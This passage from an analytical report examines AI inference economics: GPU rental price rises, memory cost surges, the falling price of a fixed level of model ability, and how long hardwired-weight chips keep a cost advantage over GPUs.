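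These figures use peak arithmetic speed, which decode often can't reach. Epoch also multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in them, so a chip that does twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones scores the same at either precision. Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Google's and Amazon's in-house chips are priced near what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. That is part of why a 2024 Google TPU offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while the GB300 offers 2.3 times.

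Progress in inference may be faster than peak arithmetic speeds suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Energy efficiency improves more slowly than cost. Older Epoch figures, which ALLPCB reposted, show operations per watt doubling every three years, or about 26% a year. If both trends hold, a dollar's worth of new chips will need about 18% more power each year than the year before. At 26% a year, it would take about 23 years to close the 200-fold efficiency gap between a busy H100 and the estimated limit for conventional transistors.

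### Rents that rose when most people expected them to fall

H100 rents fell for most of the chip's life, then rose. Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* put the fall at 64% by December 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the one-year contract price rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, although many observers had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Sources in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* describe a smaller rise of 20% to 30% over roughly the same period.

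GPU rental prices kept rising in the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports September prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. The cloud company Nebius raised its rates on October 1, and TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists the old and new prices.

| Dollars per GPU-hour | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, September 7, 2026 | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | – |
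| Nebius on demand, before October 1 | 3.85 | 4.50 | 7.15 | 7.85 |
| Nebius on demand, from October 1 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |

At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave market-implied prices of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

These numbers are not one continuous series, because customers who rent by the hour pay more than those who commit for a year. Prices also vary by measure, even for one chip in one week. In mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in the median advertisement, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But every measure that covers more than a few weeks of 2026 shows prices rising.

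Serving Llama 3.1 8B to a full batch of 64 users costs about 3 cents per million tokens on an H200 that costs a large cloud company $1.22 an hour. At Ornn's rental price of $4.56 an hour, it costs about 10 cents. A chip built for one model therefore looks much better against a rented GPU than against an owned one, although some of that difference would disappear if the shortage ended.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

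The largest declines are in the price of matching an older model. For models that had set a record on one of six benchmarks, Epoch AI tracked the lowest token price of any model that scored at least as well. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In March 2023, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2.00 per million tokens. Sixteen months later Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's chip, scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge and cost 10 cents. In 2024 the venture capital firm a16z estimated that prices fell tenfold each year, based on a drop from $60 to 6 cents in three years.

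Price per token can mislead, since newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running an entire benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on difficult science questions and 11.7-fold on competition math. The estimate for software engineering is a 4.7-fold annual fall, but it rests on only 13 data points, and the plausible range includes an increase.

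Those rates apply only to models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the declines were 3.8-fold for science and 7.0-fold for math.

Customers who always buy the newest and best model have not seen the same savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reached a compatible result from list prices, which halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones but follow no clear downward trend for flagship models.

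### Where the savings came from

Nobody has separately measured how much of the price drop comes from cheaper hardware, lower-precision numbers, smaller models, better serving software and thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues come closest. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near cost. They therefore treat the price trend for open models as technical progress and attribute the additional fall across all models to shrinking margins. They then divide out hardware, using an earlier Epoch estimate that a given amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year, and attribute the rest to better models and software.

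| Yearly improvement factor | Science questions | Competition math |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All together (multiplied) | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The margin row is the least certain, partly because closed models may also have improved faster than open ones for technical reasons, which this method would count as competition. Other evidence still points to high margins. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered R1 for 55 cents. Du argues that no company could have offered that price profitably if reasoning models were inherently expensive to run.

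Du estimates that hardware's contribution to the price decline was slightly below zero and assigns the rest to a residual, which covers everything GPU prices don't explain. The residual therefore gives little evidence of which kind of software or model improvement mattered. Still, both studies find that most of the savings came from outside the hardware.

The threefold yearly gain in models and software is harder to split into its causes. Part of it comes from quantization, which uses numbers with fewer bits. *Position* (2026) estimates that, for a model with 65 billion weights, quantization alone cuts energy per token by about 66%, a threefold improvement, while compressing the KV cache cuts it by about 54%. These estimates combine separately published results and aren't from a controlled test. An operator can also make each change only once.

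Better serving software has also helped lower prices, as Nvidia's gains on existing GPUs suggest, but smaller and sparser models have probably helped the most. Google attributes most of its energy savings per prompt to better models, though that is evidence about one company's energy use, not its prices.

A hardwired chip gets none of the gains from better models until its next respin.

### What raised costs in 2025 and 2026

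Memory has become the largest source of higher costs. DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, those increases raised prices to about 2.5 times their earlier level in six months. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates by the research company Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. Those estimates imply that the average price per unit of memory rose about 4.5-fold.

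DRAM contract prices are rising more slowly. TrendForce expects them, including HBM, to rise another 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Long-term agreements with price ceilings now cover nearly half of purchases, which holds prices down somewhat.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory (DRAM and flash storage) makes up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and forecasts 68% for 2027. If total spending grows by 50% in 2027, as expected, spending on memory would more than double, and spending on everything else, including logic chips, buildings and networks, would fall by about 9%.

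HBM was getting more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary DRAM got cheaper between 2022 and 2025, with its cost per gigabyte falling to 54% of its 2022 level and its cost per unit of bandwidth to 45%. Ma and Patterson attribute HBM's rise to harder manufacturing and packaging, since stacks have grown from 4 dies in the first generation to as many as 16.

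TrendForce forecasts a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of memory, so its memory alone would cost roughly $6,900 to $12,700. An entire H100 sold for about $26,000 in 2025.

Nvidia has told large customers to expect servers shipping in early 2027 to cost 15% to 17% more because of higher memory costs, according to reports by Bloomberg and The Information summarized in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026).

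Other supplies are short too. SemiAnalysis described a shortage of wafers for TSMC's 3-nanometer process in spring 2026, and rising prices for data-center space and gas turbines. Some server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and operators responded by delaying or canceling new clusters.

Power supply can't respond quickly to rising demand because a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch's dashboard. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, but operations per watt improve by only 26% a year, so the electricity needed to run each year's new chips is roughly double the previous year's.

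### The sources of progress that are running down

For decades each new manufacturing process made transistors cheaper, even though the wafers cost more, because many more transistors fit on each wafer. This still holds for logic but hardly at all for SRAM. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometers on both its 5-nanometer process and N3E, its widely used 3-nanometer process. N3E can fit about 60% more logic into a given area than the 5-nanometer process.

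Suppose a chip is half logic and half SRAM, and a wafer on the new process costs 25% more (an invented figure). Relative to the old chip, the new one has an area of:

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81

After multiplying by the higher wafer price, the same chip costs 2% more than before. A chip that is nine-tenths logic would cost 17% less, and one made entirely of SRAM would cost 25% more. This hurts Groq's and Cerebras's SRAM-based approach most. Chips with hardwired weights might be less affected if the circuits around the weights shrink like logic, but the SRAM for the KV cache would still not shrink.

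DRAM capacity is also growing more slowly. Ma and Patterson note that memory makers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, or 26% to 59% a year. The latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years, or less than 15% a year.

Shorter number formats have also been a major source of speed. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit performance of AI chips grew by 36% a year and that formats designed for AI added further gains. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a weight is a single bit. Quality already suffers with so few bits, as it did on the HC1.

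Verhelst and colleagues attribute most gains in AI chips to five techniques, which are adding parallel multipliers, reusing data, shortening numbers, skipping zeros, and computing near or inside memory. Shortening numbers and skipping zeros can't be repeated indefinitely, and adding multipliers requires cheaper transistors, so reusing data and computing near or inside memory look more promising.

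### Ma and Patterson's four proposals

Ma and Patterson suggest four research directions, all aimed at memory or the delay between chips, which they see as the two bottlenecks in decode.

**High-bandwidth flash.** Flash is the memory in phones and solid-state drives. Stacking flash dies as HBM makers stack DRAM could give about ten times the capacity at the same read speed:

| | One HBM4 stack | One flash stack |
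|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | 40 W | under 80 W |
| Delay before data arrive | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | thousands of nanoseconds |

A trillion weights at 8 bits would fit in two flash stacks instead of 21 HBM stacks. Flash suits weights well because they stay fixed, and an operator could still load a new model, unlike with a hardwired chip. But flash wears out after repeated writes, so it can't hold a KV cache that changes with every token, and the chip would still need some HBM. Flash also takes up to twice as much power as HBM for the same bandwidth, so it would not bring the energy savings of hardwired weights.

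**Processing near memory** puts the arithmetic on a separate die close to the memory. Ma and Patterson prefer it to processing in memory, which puts small processors on the memory die itself. Processing in memory gets 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, compared with 2 to 5 times for near-memory designs, but software has to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. Near-memory designs allow pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. Processing in memory could still make sense on a phone, with one user and a small model.

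**3D stacking.** Vertical connections through the silicon can be much wider than connections along a chip's edge, so a custom stack could offer more bandwidth than HBM and use less power. Heat is harder to remove from a stack, but decode needs so little arithmetic per byte that the processor can run at a low voltage and clock speed.

Engineers could speed up the interconnect by arranging the network so that messages pass through fewer links, and by letting the switches add up partial results on the way. Chips could also put small incoming messages straight into SRAM. If a message is late, Ma and Patterson suggest using an earlier result in its place, as long as answer quality stays acceptable. Google's TPU 8i already follows part of this advice by lowering the maximum number of links a message crosses.

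All four would help programmable chips, which would weaken the case for hardwired weights. But most are still research, and Ma and Patterson give no dates for products.

### Forecasts for the next few years

The main argument that prices will keep falling is that models and software keep improving. If they improve threefold a year, they can outweigh quite large increases in hardware costs. For example, if GPU rents rise by 40% in a year but a task needs only a third of the GPU time, the cost of the task still falls by 53%. Epoch AI looked back on its price data at the end of 2025 and wrote that any current AI capability would soon be very cheap if the trends continued.

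Memory should also push costs up more slowly. TrendForce forecasts that general-purpose DRAM prices will rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. Those increases compound to between 8% and 31% over the year, so prices would not return to their old level. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027. Ma and Patterson believe the long-term pattern will resume after the surge, with ordinary DRAM getting cheaper and HBM more expensive.

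There are also good reasons to expect price declines to slow. SemiAnalysis predicted in spring 2026 that GPU rents were more likely to rise than fall, and they have risen since. It reasoned that customers who get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools can afford to pay more. Epoch warns that the fastest declines in token prices occurred in the last year of its data and may not persist.

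Du's figures suggest that the price declines may already have ended. Quality per dollar at the price frontier rose 4.1-fold during 2024 but only 4% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Gundlach and colleagues, however, found large declines through November 2025. Their estimate averages over the whole period, so it could hide a late slowdown. Du's quality score runs from 0 to 100 and may miss gains among models that already score well. Gundlach and colleagues also count the tokens each model uses, so their figure is a better guide to what a task costs.

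Costs may also fall more slowly for hard tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord argues, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), that reinforcement learning improves models largely by making them think longer. Users pay for that extra thinking every time they use the model, unlike training, which the developer pays for once. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI responds that the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly after a model first reaches it. Both can be right, because spending on the hardest problems may keep growing while problems that were hard last year become cheap to solve.

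The price of a given level of AI ability will probably keep falling over the next year or two, but more slowly than in 2024. The fall would nearly stop only if two trends went badly at once, for example if models and software improved just 1.5-fold a year while compute rents kept rising by 40%.

### A fixed chip's gain, measured in years

A hardwired chip gives a one-time improvement. Dividing logarithms converts it into years of ordinary progress:

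years = ln(one-time gain) / ln(yearly improvement factor)

| One-time cost saving | Hardware trend only (1.49 a year) | Models and software (3 a year) | Price at fixed ability (5 a year) | Price at fixed ability (10 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 times | 3.5 years | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 5.8 years | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 times | 7.5 years | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

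The second row is the best-supported estimate for the HC1, since its tokens cost about a quarter as much as those of a busy H200. Better GPUs alone would take three and a half years to cut costs that much, while everything that makes a given ability cheaper, taken together, would do so in seven to eleven months.

Which column applies depends on whether the customer can switch models. If a customer needs one particular model, the GPU can improve only through better hardware and serving software, so the fixed chip's lead lasts longest. Most customers just need the task done and can switch to a smaller model, so the right-hand columns apply to them.

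The fixed chip has a longer lead in energy use. The HC1 uses about an eighth as much energy per token as an H100 serving 64 users, a gain that would take nine years at the older trend in operations per watt. For a data center with a fixed power supply, this might matter more than the cost of the chips.

Expensive memory only modestly strengthens the case for a fixed chip. At TrendForce's 2027 prices, the HBM4 needed to hold one copy of gpt-oss-120b's weights at 4 bits would cost about $1,400 to $2,600. Saving that amount per copy would cover the HNLPU study's $44.3 million respin only after roughly 17,000 to 32,000 copies, and the chip would still need memory for the KV cache.

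An operator could keep the advantage by ordering a new version of the chip every year, but the chips would always lag behind GPUs. If new chips arrive two months after a model is finished and serve for a year, the model in them is between 2 and 14 months old, or 8 months on average. If models and software improve threefold a year, an eight-month lag could reduce a fourfold gain over GPUs to as little as 1.9-fold. By the fourteenth month, the gain could be as little as 1.1-fold.
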